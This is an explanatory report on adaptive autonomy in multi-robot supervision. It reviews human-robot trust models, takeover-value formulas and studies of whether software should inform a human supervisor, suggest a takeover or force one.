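# Advising or forcing a human supervisor to take control of a robot: trust-based support in adaptive autonomy

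## One supervisor, several robots and the question of who decides

In adaptive autonomy, the division of control between a person and a machine changes during a task. In one common form, a single supervisor oversees several robots that mostly run themselves, and can take control of any of them. The supervisor cannot watch everything, so engineers write programs that estimate which robots will manage alone and which need a person. Engineers disagree about whether such a program should then show the supervisor its estimates, recommend which robot to take over, or hand over the controls without asking.

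Suppose a rescue worker in a van outside a collapsed car park is supervising six tracked robots inside it. Robot 2 has stopped at a gap in the floor and needs a new route. At the same moment, robot 5 begins to drift off its planned path towards a ramp, though it has reported no fault. The supervisor is looking at robot 2, both because it has stopped and because its last picture might show a hand. For each robot, the computer keeps a trust estimate, which is an estimate of how reliably the robot will do its current task unaided. Robot 5's has just dropped from 0.9 to 0.4. Robot 2's is still high because, although it is stuck, waiting does it no harm.

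The computer could turn robot 5's icon orange, display a message advising the supervisor to take over robot 5, or switch her main screen to robot 5's camera and give her joystick control of it. She may have a good reason to stay with robot 2, or she may not have noticed robot 5, and the two cases look much the same to an observer.

A trust estimate is distinct from human trust, which is the supervisor's own willingness to rely on a robot. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) modeled human trust in a study with 51 participants. In the van, the estimate and the supervisor's trust might well differ, since she has no particular reason to doubt robot 5.

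### Supervisory control and the shortage of attention

The car park example is invented, but some people do supervise several robots alone. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency contest held in tunnels, urban undergrounds and caves, only one person per team could direct the robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the control screen that NASA JPL's team, CoSTAR, built for that person. The team normally sent out four to six ground robots. Each had more than 30 sensor and status readings that the supervisor might need, or over 180 for a team of six. An indicator flashed red when a robot had fallen over, was low on battery or needed assistance, and one click took the supervisor to that robot.

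The same person also had to check the robots' reports of objects they had found. In the team's earlier interface, each report took about 90 seconds to review, so forty reports would fill an hour, the longest exploration time the rules allowed, and leave no time to supervise the robots. The redesign cut this to about 15 seconds per report.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. The person sets goals and watches, while software on the machine steers from moment to moment. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), a review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisor roles: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. The dispute over whether to advise or force the supervisor to take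 control concerns the step from monitoring to intervening.

The contest pushed people into this role. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) records that in the Tunnel Event the team's operator told each robot where to go and how to get there. Later, the operator's job was to coordinate the group without following any single robot's movements. Fleets may grow much larger. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) foresee factories with hundreds of humanoid robots on one site, and they hold that success still requires that people can anticipate, rely on and override the fleet.

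A supervisor's attention limits how many robots she can handle. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) describes a simple model of this limit. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below some threshold. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to its best performance. If each robot runs well alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the supervisor can attend to five others while one runs, so she can handle at most 50/10 + 1 = 6 robots.

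That figure is too high, because switching between robots takes time. The supervisor has to work out where the new robot is, which way it faces and what it was doing. If that takes five seconds, each visit lasts 15 seconds instead of 10. She can then visit only three other robots in the gap (45 seconds, plus 5 to get her bearings back at the first), so the limit drops from six to four.

The model also assumes that robots need help one at a time. In practice several may need it at once, and Wong and Seet report a later extension for such cases. Somebody or something then has to choose which robot to help, and people may not choose well under time pressure. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found that people in a simulated rescue task scored best with four to six robots and worse with eight, even though they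 could have left two idle.

Adaptive autonomy is one answer to the shortage. Control can change for one robot and stay as it is for the rest, so the supervisor needs to step in only where the software falls short. Wong and Seet give the example of a ground robot that can detect obstacles on the floor but not holes in it. The supervisor suspends its automatic navigation and steers it past the holes by hand while the other robots keep exploring. They call this sliding autonomy, and in their basic version the user makes the change. A program can also trigger it, for instance when it detects that the person is overloaded or that a robot has broken down, and then it matters how much say the person keeps.

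### A ladder of support

The options range from no help to a switch that the supervisor cannot refuse. The table applies each option to robot 5. Its last column gives the nearest level on the ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank introduced in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The level numbers follow the later version in the review by Chen and colleagues.

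| Rung | What happens with robot 5 | Nearest classic level |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The supervisor finds the problem by looking through the cameras | 1 |
| Status display | A panel shows every robot's trust estimate, and robot 5's bar has shrunk | none |
| Alert | Robot 5's icon flashes and a tone sounds | none |
| Suggestion | A message names robot 5 as the one to take over, and she may ignore it | 4 |
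| Action with consent | The system prepares the switch and makes it when she presses "accept" | 5 |
| Action after a veto period | A countdown runs, and control passes to her unless she presses "cancel" | 6 |
| Forced switch | Control passes to her at once, with no way to refuse | 7 or above |

The status display and the alert have no level of their own because the classic scale grades who decides and who acts, and they belong to the earlier stage of gathering and interpreting information. An alert also gives the supervisor less help than a suggestion. If Robots 2 and 5 both set off alerts, the supervisor still has to choose between them, whereas a suggestion would compare the two and recommend one.

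Consent and veto work similarly when the supervisor has time to respond, but they differ when she does nothing. If she doesn't respond, robot 5 carries on alone under consent, whereas under a veto period she is driving it ten seconds later. A supervisor who needs help choosing is often too busy to answer, so designers who pick between these two options are largely picking what happens when she doesn't. The literature calls them management by consent and management by exception.

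On the classic scale, a higher level usually means that the machine does more and the person less. This can be misleading for a forced switch to manual control, where the computer has full authority over *when* the change happens but the person ends up doing more of the driving. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, uses the term invocation authority for the power to decide when automation comes into play. The ladder measures that power, not how much work the supervisor has afterwards.

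### Three things called forced

Researchers use words like "forced", "dictated" and "mandated" for at least three different events, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Forced attention means that the system sends the supervisor to a particular robot. Crandall and colleagues built a clear example of it. In their Manual mode, the person clicked on whichever robot they wanted to serve. In Guided mode, the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, and the person still chose. In Auto mode, the person had only a "Next" button, and the computer picked the robot. The robots did their own navigation in all three modes, while the person set a goal, adjusted a route or helped with a visual search. Even Auto mode was less absolute than the word "dictate" suggests, because people could untick a robot they did not want to deal with.

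In a forced handover, the system switches a task from automation to manual control, whether or not the person agrees. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, did this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine readings. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, the system returned the engine task for ten minutes, to everyone in one group and, in another, only to those whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The handover was meant to keep people alert, and the engine automation did not have to be failing when they took over. Making a supervisor take over robot 5 as it drifts towards a ramp uses forced handover for a different purpose, to rescue the robot.

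In forced automation, by contrast, the system gives a task to the software, typically because the person seems overloaded. Clamann had forty people do a simulated air-traffic-control task while monitoring gauges. The study used their performance on the gauges to measure workload and determine when to change the division of labour in the traffic task. The computer suggested the change in one trial and imposed it in the other.

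The results of an experiment on one of these do not necessarily apply to the others. Forced automation reduces the supervisor's work, while forced handover adds to it, often at short notice. Forced attention falls between the two, because she needs time to understand the robot's situation but its software keeps running. A forced handover nearly always includes forced attention, since nobody can steer a robot without looking at it, but forced attention does not have to include a handover. A person who copes well when a computer chooses the next robot might still cope badly when she suddenly has to steer it. From here on, this report uses the three terms separately and never uses "forced" alone to mean all of them.

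### What counts as a better result

Four measures come up again and again in this research.

Workload is the mental demand of a task. Wong and Seet note that it has no agreed definition, though most definitions assume that mental capacity is finite and that work uses it up. Experimenters often measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. A supervisor who is judging whether robot 2's picture shows a hand while planning a route for robot 4 has a high workload, even if they barely move. When workload gets too high, people may settle for an adequate plan or drop parts of the job, sometimes the important parts.

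Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This three-part definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and Wong and Seet adopt it, as do Chen and colleagues. A supervisor has situation awareness if she sees that robot 5 is off its path, understands that its tracks are slipping, and foresees that it will slide down the ramp. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a later account of the CoSTAR system, treats high situation awareness as the condition for reacting quickly when something fails. A low workload does not guarantee it, because someone with very little to do can lose track of the robots just as thoroughly as someone with too much.

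Complacency means checking automation too little when it usually works. For example, after robot 5 has correctly reported a clear path forty times, the supervisor stops opening its camera view and misses that the forty-first report is wrong. The better the automation, the more tempting it is to stop checking. Supervisors can become complacent about the trust estimates too. A supervisor who has learned that the computer always flags the right robot may stop looking at the others.

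Joint performance is the result that the supervisor and the robots achieve together. In the simulation by Crandall and colleagues, a team that collected 15 tokens from a building and left 3 robots inside scored 15 − 3 = 12, regardless of who was to blame for the loss. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared robots with and without a supervisor over 16 real search-and-rescue missions, which is one way to test whether the person adds anything. Joint performance also has to include the robot that the supervisor leaves when she switches to another. A forced handover can save robot 5 as designed and still make the mission go worse if she never gets back to the picture of the hand.

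### Four positions

Some people would give the supervisor only information, arguing that she knows things the computer does not, so the screen should show the robots' condition clearly and leave the choice to her. Those who favour suggestions answer that she has no time to compare six robots, and that recommending a specific one spares her most of that work while still letting her refuse. Supporters of forced handover argue that when she misses or ignores good advice, the system should put her in control of the failing robot anyway. Others would have the system adapt during the mission, starting with advice and moving towards compulsion only as the danger grows or the supervisor fails to respond.

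## How a trust estimate identifies the robot that needs a person

The drop in robot 5's trust estimate from 0.9 to 0.4 applies only to robot 5, so it doesn't show whether the supervisor would do better with the joystick. Before recommending a takeover, the computer has to compare the robot's chance of finishing its task alone with the supervisor's chance of finishing it by hand, and allow for the burden the switch puts on her.

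Identifying the robot that needs a person takes two estimates, the robot's chance of success (*r*) and the supervisor's (*h*). The supervisor's trust in the robot is a third quantity. It is often confused with *r*, partly because researchers also use "trust estimate" to mean a computed guess at how much the supervisor trusts a robot.

### How the wrong number gives the wrong advice

Human trust can be a poor guide to a robot's competence. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted a robotic arm when it was competent, and about as much when it was incompetent but attentive to them. A program that relied on their trust to judge competence would have failed to identify the incompetent arm as needing a person.

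The simulation in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) produced an even wider gap. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust (73.2) and the lowest task success (33.4%), while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust (38.2). No people took part, so the result shows only that plausible rules for trust can produce such a mismatch.

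Leaving out *h* causes a different mistake. If dust has blocked robot 3's camera, its *r* may be 0.3, but the supervisor would have to steer using the same camera. A program that always picked the lowest *r* would keep sending her to robot 3.

Willingness to help is also different from ability. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates how likely a person is to agree to a request. In one run, the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, and the person accepted the next two requests. The estimate rose to 0.8, though the person's skill with scissors had presumably not changed.

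### Following human trust over time

Human trust still matters to a support program, because a supervisor who distrusts a robot is more likely to interrupt it. The simplest models treat trust as a number that moves a little at each time step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2015), in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, use this equation for the supervisor's trust in one robot:

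T(k) = A·T(k−1) + B₁·P(k) − B₂·P(k−1) + D₁·F(k) − D₂·F(k−1)

T(k) is trust at step k, P is the robot's performance, F is its fault rate, and the other letters are constants specific to the person, robot and task. T(k) depends on the previous level of trust and on the latest and previous values of P and F. With made-up constants (A = 1, B₁ and B₂ both 0.5, and no change from the fault terms), a fall in performance from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers trust by 0.15.

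A second equation of the same form tracks the robot's "trust" in the supervisor, which is an estimate of her ability based on her performance and fault rate.

The scheduling program is designed to keep both the supervisor's trust in each robot and each robot's trust in her within set limits. It sends her to the robot she is closest to trusting too much, which may not be the robot in trouble. If a robot's trust in her falls too low, the program also gives her more time at the controls so that the robot's trust can recover. This seems backwards for rescuing robot 5, because low trust is evidence that she steers badly, and that is a reason to keep her off the joystick.

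The team tested the scheduler in a simulation with three robots over 200 time steps, and every trust level stayed within its limits. But they chose the constants instead of fitting them to data from people, and they drew the fault rates from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half were negative. The simulation shows that such a schedule can work if trust behaves as the equations assume. *Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, 2020) describes a later project that fits a network of linked probabilities to each user. The network is used to infer how much the user trusts each robot from the robots' performance and the user's interventions.

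In a linear equation like the one above, a good surprise raises trust as much as an equally large bad one lowers it, but many people don't react that way. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* handles this with a switched linear model that has one set of constants for performance below expectations and another for performance that meets or beats them.

Its participants supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors in a 50 km by 50 km area. They could narrow the formation, which made detection more reliable but slowed the search, or widen it. They also reported each rise or fall in their trust, in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting.

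Performance, the model's input, is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the longer-term rate. The update rule is

new trust = a × old trust + b × performance + g

where a, b and g depend on whether performance is below zero. The full model has six modes, because each of the two cases has extra versions for trust very close to 0% or 100%, which keep the figure on the scale.

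The researchers sorted participants into three groups. The largest group had about 59% of the participants, and its b was 24.2 for disappointing performance and 8.88 for good performance. If trust is at 60% and performance is 0.05 below expectations, trust falls to 0.998 × 60 − 24.2 × 0.05 + 0.22, or about 58.9%. Performance 0.05 above expectations raises trust only to about 60.5%.

They called this group ambivalent. About a third of participants were "pessimistic", meaning their trust fell quickly and rose slowly, and about 8% were "optimistic", with the reverse pattern. The individual constants need careful interpretation, though, because b was negative in the pessimistic group, which, taken literally, means that finding survivors faster lowered people's trust.

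Even a perfect version of this model would predict only how much the supervisor trusts the formation, not which robot would do better if she controlled it.

### When a robot should ask for help

A model of human trust is more useful when a robot can act on it. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that picks objects off grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks the supervisor to pick it up using a joystick. If the robot tries alone, the supervisor can let it continue or interrupt and pick up the object herself.

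The team scores 3 points when the robot succeeds alone, 1 when it asks for help, 0 when the person interrupts, and −4 when it fails. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle blocks the direct path.

The researchers plan the robot's choices with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard method for making decisions when something important is hidden. Here the hidden thing is whether the supervisor's trust is high or low. The robot keeps a probability, *b*, that it is high, and updates it after each object:

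new *b* = P(high next, if high now) × *b* + P(high next, if low now) × (1 − *b*)

The two probabilities depend on how hard the object was, what the robot did and how it turned out. The estimates come from 33 people's behaviour over 71 objects each. With hard objects, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low.

If nobody interrupts, the robot earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points by trying a hard object alone. Interruptions reduce that average to 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 when trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 when trust is low. Asking for help always earns 1 point. The two choices have the same average when *b* is about 0.73, and the full calculation, which covers many steps ahead, gave the same threshold. The robot therefore asks for help with hard objects unless *b* exceeds 0.73, and never asks with easy ones.

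Suppose *b* starts at 0.82, the researchers' estimate for a new supervisor, and the robot then fails with a hard object. The estimated probabilities are 0.67 and 0.12, so *b* falls to 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.57. The robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises *b* slightly because, in the model, low trust has a 13% chance of recovering when the robot asks. After four requests, *b* reaches 0.75 and the robot tries a hard object alone again.

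The robot's own chance of succeeding with a hard object stays at 75% throughout. It asks for help because the supervisor would probably interrupt anyway. The scoring also gives 1 point for asking however well she handles the joystick, so *h* doesn't affect the decision.

The researchers tested the policy by having new participants work with two versions of the robot, one trust-aware and one that ignored trust, for 40 objects each. Among the 18 people whose data they analysed, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware version and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference. People also rated their trust higher after using the trust-aware version (50.7 compared with 44.9).

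The rival policy never asked for help, but a tiny change in the data would have made it ask for help with every hard object. The researchers estimated that trying a hard object alone earned 1.02 points on average, while asking earned 1. The experiment shows that asking selectively beat never asking. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been a useful third comparison.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, then gave the supervisor a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. Their newer model treats trust as a continuous number. After each object, the robot multiplies the previous trust value by 0.92, then adds 0.78 if it succeeded with a hard object, subtracts 0.43 if it failed, or adds 0.52 if it asked for help. If trust starts at 7, success with a hard object raises it to 7.22 and failure lowers it to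 6.01.

During the test, the robot estimated trust from behaviour, without asking for ratings. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Only five people took part, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

### Reading trust from commands

With two robots, the supervisor's messages offer another clue. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) simulates a rescue in which one person and two robots search buildings after an earthquake. Only the robots can detect a gas leak that may cause an explosion. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or send it to a building, and the robot may refuse if it has a more urgent task.

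The model gives each message a rate that depends on past messages, the sender and trust. A practice phase shows how these factors affect the rates for each person. The program then estimates trust by finding the level that would make the latest messages most likely. If someone sent more "What are you doing?" messages during practice to the robot they trusted less, a later burst of these messages lowers the estimate.

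The trust estimate sets how readily a robot refuses orders that conflict with its own plan. While trust is steady, more trust gives the robot more independence. At the start, or after something has damaged trust, the robot tries to build trust by explaining its decisions or describing the danger it has detected. This approach is called trust-preserved shared autonomy.

The researchers compared the new system with robots whose independence stayed fixed at a level based on each person's trust ratings from practice. With the new system, the 16 students completed the rescue without an explosion in almost every trial, significantly more often than with the fixed one, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the new system, though two still wanted a manual override. Completion times did not differ significantly, but the researchers timed only the successful trials.

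The new system both tracked trust and tried to repair it, so the study doesn't show which of the two helped. The study also tested robots that sometimes overrule a person's orders, but did not establish which robot a person should take over.

### What a takeover would gain

A supervisor choosing which robot to help needs to know how much the help would improve the outcome. *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren, 2023) defines the value of assistance as the expected cost of a robot's route without help minus the expected cost with help. The paper's example shows why uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide which robot to help. A drone can tell one of two robots exactly where it is. Both robots are equally unsure of their position, but one is near an obstacle. That robot needs the drone more if the robots can't sense the obstacle, but less if they can, because it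 can then use the obstacle as a landmark.

The same idea gives a simple formula for a takeover. Let V be the value of a robot's task and c the cost of switching to it. If the robot continues alone, the expected result is V × *r*. If the supervisor takes over, it is V × *h* − c. The gain is the difference:

gain = V(*h* − *r*) − c

Here is an illustrative case with three robots and a switching cost of 0.5.

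| Robot | Task value V | Robot's chance *r* | Supervisor's chance *h* | Gain from taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 × 0.10 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 10 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| C | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 20 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The supervisor should take over robot B, even though robot A has the lowest trust estimate and robot C has the most valuable task. She can barely improve A's chances, and C hardly needs her help.

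The answer depends on *h* as much as on *r*. If her real chance with robot B is 0.80 instead of 0.95, its gain drops to 0.5, the same as the others. If the switching cost rises above 2.5, she should leave all three alone. That could easily happen when she is busy with something like the possible hand in robot 2's picture, because *c* has to include the value of whatever she abandons. The formula also gives failure a value of zero. If failure destroys the robot, the loss should be added to *V*, which makes every difference between *h* and *r* matter more.

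The formula ranks the robots, but whether to suggest the top-ranked one or force the supervisor to switch to it depends partly on how good the supervisor's own choices are.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this comparison with real people. They trained a neural network on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. A further output decided when to alert the supervisor. The network sent most alerts when the robot's prospects were poor, and among those cases it sent more when help looked likely to work.

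Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors, while also checking its reports of objects. In ten-minute sessions, the robot explored an average of 678 m² with the learned alerts, 596 m² with simple alerts for being stuck or making no progress, and 569 m² with no alerts. The learned system also sent fewer alerts than the simple one, 10.7 compared with 17.0, and people reported the lowest workload with it. Its better timing improved the result, although people's trust in the robot did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

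It is less clear how much of this came from predicting the value of help. In simulation, adding that prediction to a network that already predicted the robot's own progress raised the explored area by 7.5 m² with expert-like helpers and by about 1 m² with novice-like ones. The person might also get credit for a recovery that the robot would have made anyway. To check, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without help, and help added 7.7 m² on average. They tested one robot at a time, so nobody had to choose which of several robots to help.

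### Where the estimates break

Some of the most important events are rare, so there is little data on them. In the shelf-picking study by Mangalindan and colleagues, people seldom reached low trust, so the estimates for that state were uncertain. The 13% chance that asking for help restores trust had an error of 17 percentage points, so the true figure could well be zero. The 43% chance that a distrustful supervisor lets the robot continue had an error of 15 points. With that much error, the break-even calculation could put the robot's threshold anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79, rather than at 0.73.

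A model can also fail when conditions change. People interrupted the shelf-picking robot in 17.3% of cases when supervising it was their only job, but in 9.5% when they also had to track a ball. A program fitted to the first group would have predicted far too many interruptions from the second. Even the same person can behave differently from one session of a task to the next. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, models fitted to individuals in one session sometimes predicted their next session badly, and the pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst errors. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust fluctuates even in normal operation, and proposes measuring stand-ins for it throughout a mission. But the network that Jiang and colleagues trained in simulation still predicted progress well on the real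 robot, so changed conditions don't always make a model fail.

People's actions also don't always match the trust they report. In the ball-tracking study, Mangalindan and Srivastava found that people let the robot continue more often when they trusted it, but also when they were absorbed in tracking the ball. In their fitted model, someone with a trust level of 7 lets the robot try a hard object 67% of the time when their engagement with the ball is 5 out of 10, and 87% of the time when it is 8 out of 10. If the supervisor in the van leaves robot 5 alone, she may trust it, perhaps too much, or she may be looking at robot 2.

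## The case for showing information and leaving the choice to the supervisor

The main reason to show a supervisor the trust estimates and let her choose is that she often has information about the mission that the computer lacks.

The takeover formula gives an idea of how much the supervisor's knowledge matters. Suppose robot 5's task has a value of 10, the robot's chance of success is 0.4, hers is 0.8, and the program subtracts 0.5 for switching. The gain from taking over is 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) − 0.5 = 3.5, which favours a takeover. But only she has seen the shape in robot 2's picture. If she thinks it is probably a hand, she might subtract 8 for leaving it, and the gain becomes 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) − 8 = −4. A status display lets her combine the program's figure for robot 5 with her own judgement of robot 2.

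The supervisor can also compare the robots using facts that the program lacks. Two robots may both have a trust estimate of 0.5, but she may have heard over the radio that another team has already searched one of their rooms. And if an estimate is wrong, a status display at least doesn't add a wrong instruction to it.

Supervisors can be poor judges of their own skill, though. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts (average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8), while people with intermediate experience averaged only 4.2. Yet novices intervened less effectively than experienced people, and in some scenarios the robot did better exploring alone. A status display normally shows the robot's chance of success but not the supervisor's, so an overconfident supervisor will take over too often.

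### What a status display can show

The table lists six things that a display could show about robot 5, with invented figures.

| Information | Robot 5 | What it helps her decide | Cost of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust estimate | 0.4 | Which robot to check first | A glance, if every robot has the same scale |
| Uncertainty | Probably between 0.1 and 0.8 | Whether to act now or look at the camera first | Some thought, because people easily misjudge probabilities |
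| Trend | Down from 0.9 in ten seconds | Whether the problem is getting worse | A small graph for each robot |
| Cause | Tracks slipping | Whether she could do any better | A few words, and the knowledge to interpret them |
| Predicted outcome | Slides down the ramp | How much is at stake | More reading, and a forecast to check |
| Time left | 40 seconds | Whether she can finish something else first | A glance, but a countdown can distract her |

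Uncertainty can change the decision even when the estimate stays the same. With a switching cost of 0.5, taking over robot 5 gains 6.5 if its true chance of success is 0.1, but loses 0.5 if that chance is 0.8. Because the result depends so much on the true chance, a quick look at the robot's camera may be better than an immediate takeover.

With the time left, she may not have to choose between the robots. If she needs 5 seconds to understand robot 5's situation and 15 to steer it away from the ramp, she can spend another 20 seconds on robot 2's picture and still act in time.

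A supervisor who knows why a robot's estimate is low can better judge whether she can help. If she sees that robot 3's camera is blocked, she can tell that taking over would gain little. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) use a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in which a robot assesses its own chances using five factors: how well it has interpreted the task, how good its model is, whether the model is valid for the situation, what outcome it expects, and its past experience. A supervisor might respond differently to a robot that has misunderstood its task than to one that understands it but expects to fail.

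This information is easier to use in some formats than in others. *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people identified radar contacts as hostile or friendly. Some saw icons that looked more degraded when the identification was less certain. They did as well as people who also saw the probabilities as numbers, and better on some measures. A fading icon for robot 5 might therefore work as well as "0.4, probably between 0.1 and 0.8", and it takes up no extra space.

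### Information compared with instructions

The most direct comparison of the two comes from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display about the icing, and nine had a command display that told them what to do.

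Both kinds of display helped when the aid was accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate aid did worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar types of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Requiring perfect reliability may be too strict. Suppose a correct status display scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, while a correct instruction scores 3, because the pilot can act on it faster, and a wrong one loses 8. Instructions then score higher on average if the aid is right more than about 83% of the time. A correct instruction might help a supervisor comparing six robots even more than it helps a pilot with one aircraft. But the average depends on how often the aid fails in unfamiliar situations, and designers usually have the least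 data on those.

### Showing how confident the system is

An aid's overall reliability can hide large differences between situations. A robot that finishes 80% of its tasks might nearly always succeed on dry concrete but fail half the time on wet ramps.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. A supervisor who has decided to leave robot 5 alone could benefit similarly from seeing its estimate keep falling.

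But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that many pilots used the confidence display to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. If such advice is right 60% of the time and there are only two options, a pilot who always rejects it will be right 40% of the time.

Their own experiment had a similar result. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only "somewhat" confident, these students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide. Overall, the confidence labels made no difference to accuracy, workload or trust.

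Conlon and colleagues tested robots' self-assessments, which are closer to the trust estimates in the van. In an online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters that ended the mission and debris that knocked the robot off course. They could switch between manual and autonomous driving at any time, but driving manually slightly reduced their bonus. Before some missions, they saw the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

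To produce this rating, the robot simulated the mission 100 times. Reaching the goal added 100 points, hitting a crater subtracted 100, and each move subtracted 1. The program then compared the total of the good results with the total of the bad ones. Suppose 60 runs earn 75 points each and 40 lose 115 each. The totals are 4,500 and 4,600, so they nearly cancel out, even though the robot reaches the goal 60% of the time. The rating therefore already includes a judgement about how bad failure is, and a supervisor who reads it as the chance of success could count the danger twice.

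People lost the robot significantly less often when they saw these ratings than when they saw none. They also abandoned more missions, which didn't count as failures, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up on hard missions. They did more of the driving themselves when the rating was "bad" or "very bad".

Another group saw ratings the program had picked at random, and people tended to follow those too. This weakens the argument that a status display protects people from wrong instructions. If the panel marks robot 5 "very bad", the supervisor may well take over without checking, just as she might after receiving an instruction to do so.

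The ratings barely changed how much people said they trusted the robot. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a review of research on the method, treats a similarly small effect in a simulated delivery task as a good sign. It suggests that people were adjusting their expectations to what the robot could do, and weren't reassured just because there was a rating.

Conlon and colleagues also warn that a rating made before the mission can quickly go out of date. Robot 5's estimate of 0.9 was no use once its tracks began to slip.

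### Research on transparency

In research on automation, "transparency" means showing people what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. In the five where people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, greater transparency tended to go with better situation awareness, lower workload and better performance. For instance, drone supervisors had better situation awareness when they could see changes to a drone's flight path.

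Showing the cause of a problem seems to help too. In a study by Skraaning and Jamieson, cited in the review, licensed nuclear operators reported better awareness when the system showed which equipment had failed and why. Showing only what had failed didn't have this effect.

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency raised workload. In one, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, possibly because people had more text to read. Graphics may avoid this problem. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), a more transparent display that used icons and graphs helped people make correct decisions faster and lowered their workload, but it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

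These results support showing more information, but they are weaker evidence for withholding suggestions. In six of the 17 experiments, people judged proposals the system had made, so those experiments tested better explanations of advice. Most of the studies also used students or other non-experts, and one had only ten participants.

### One more thing to watch

A status display gives the supervisor something else to monitor just when she has the least attention to spare. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) measured how long the extra reading takes in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*. Sixty people made ten route choices for a team of soldiers and a robot. The team had to finish with enough energy, battery and fuel.

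A group of 20 people with only a colour-coded map spent an average of 92 seconds on the ten choices. Adding figures and a bar chart raised this to 158 seconds, and adding a forecast for the rest of the mission raised it to 183. The extra time was worthwhile, because 12 of the 20 people with the basic map failed to keep enough battery or fuel, compared with 8 of the 40 who had more information. By the last choice, all three groups were taking about the same time.

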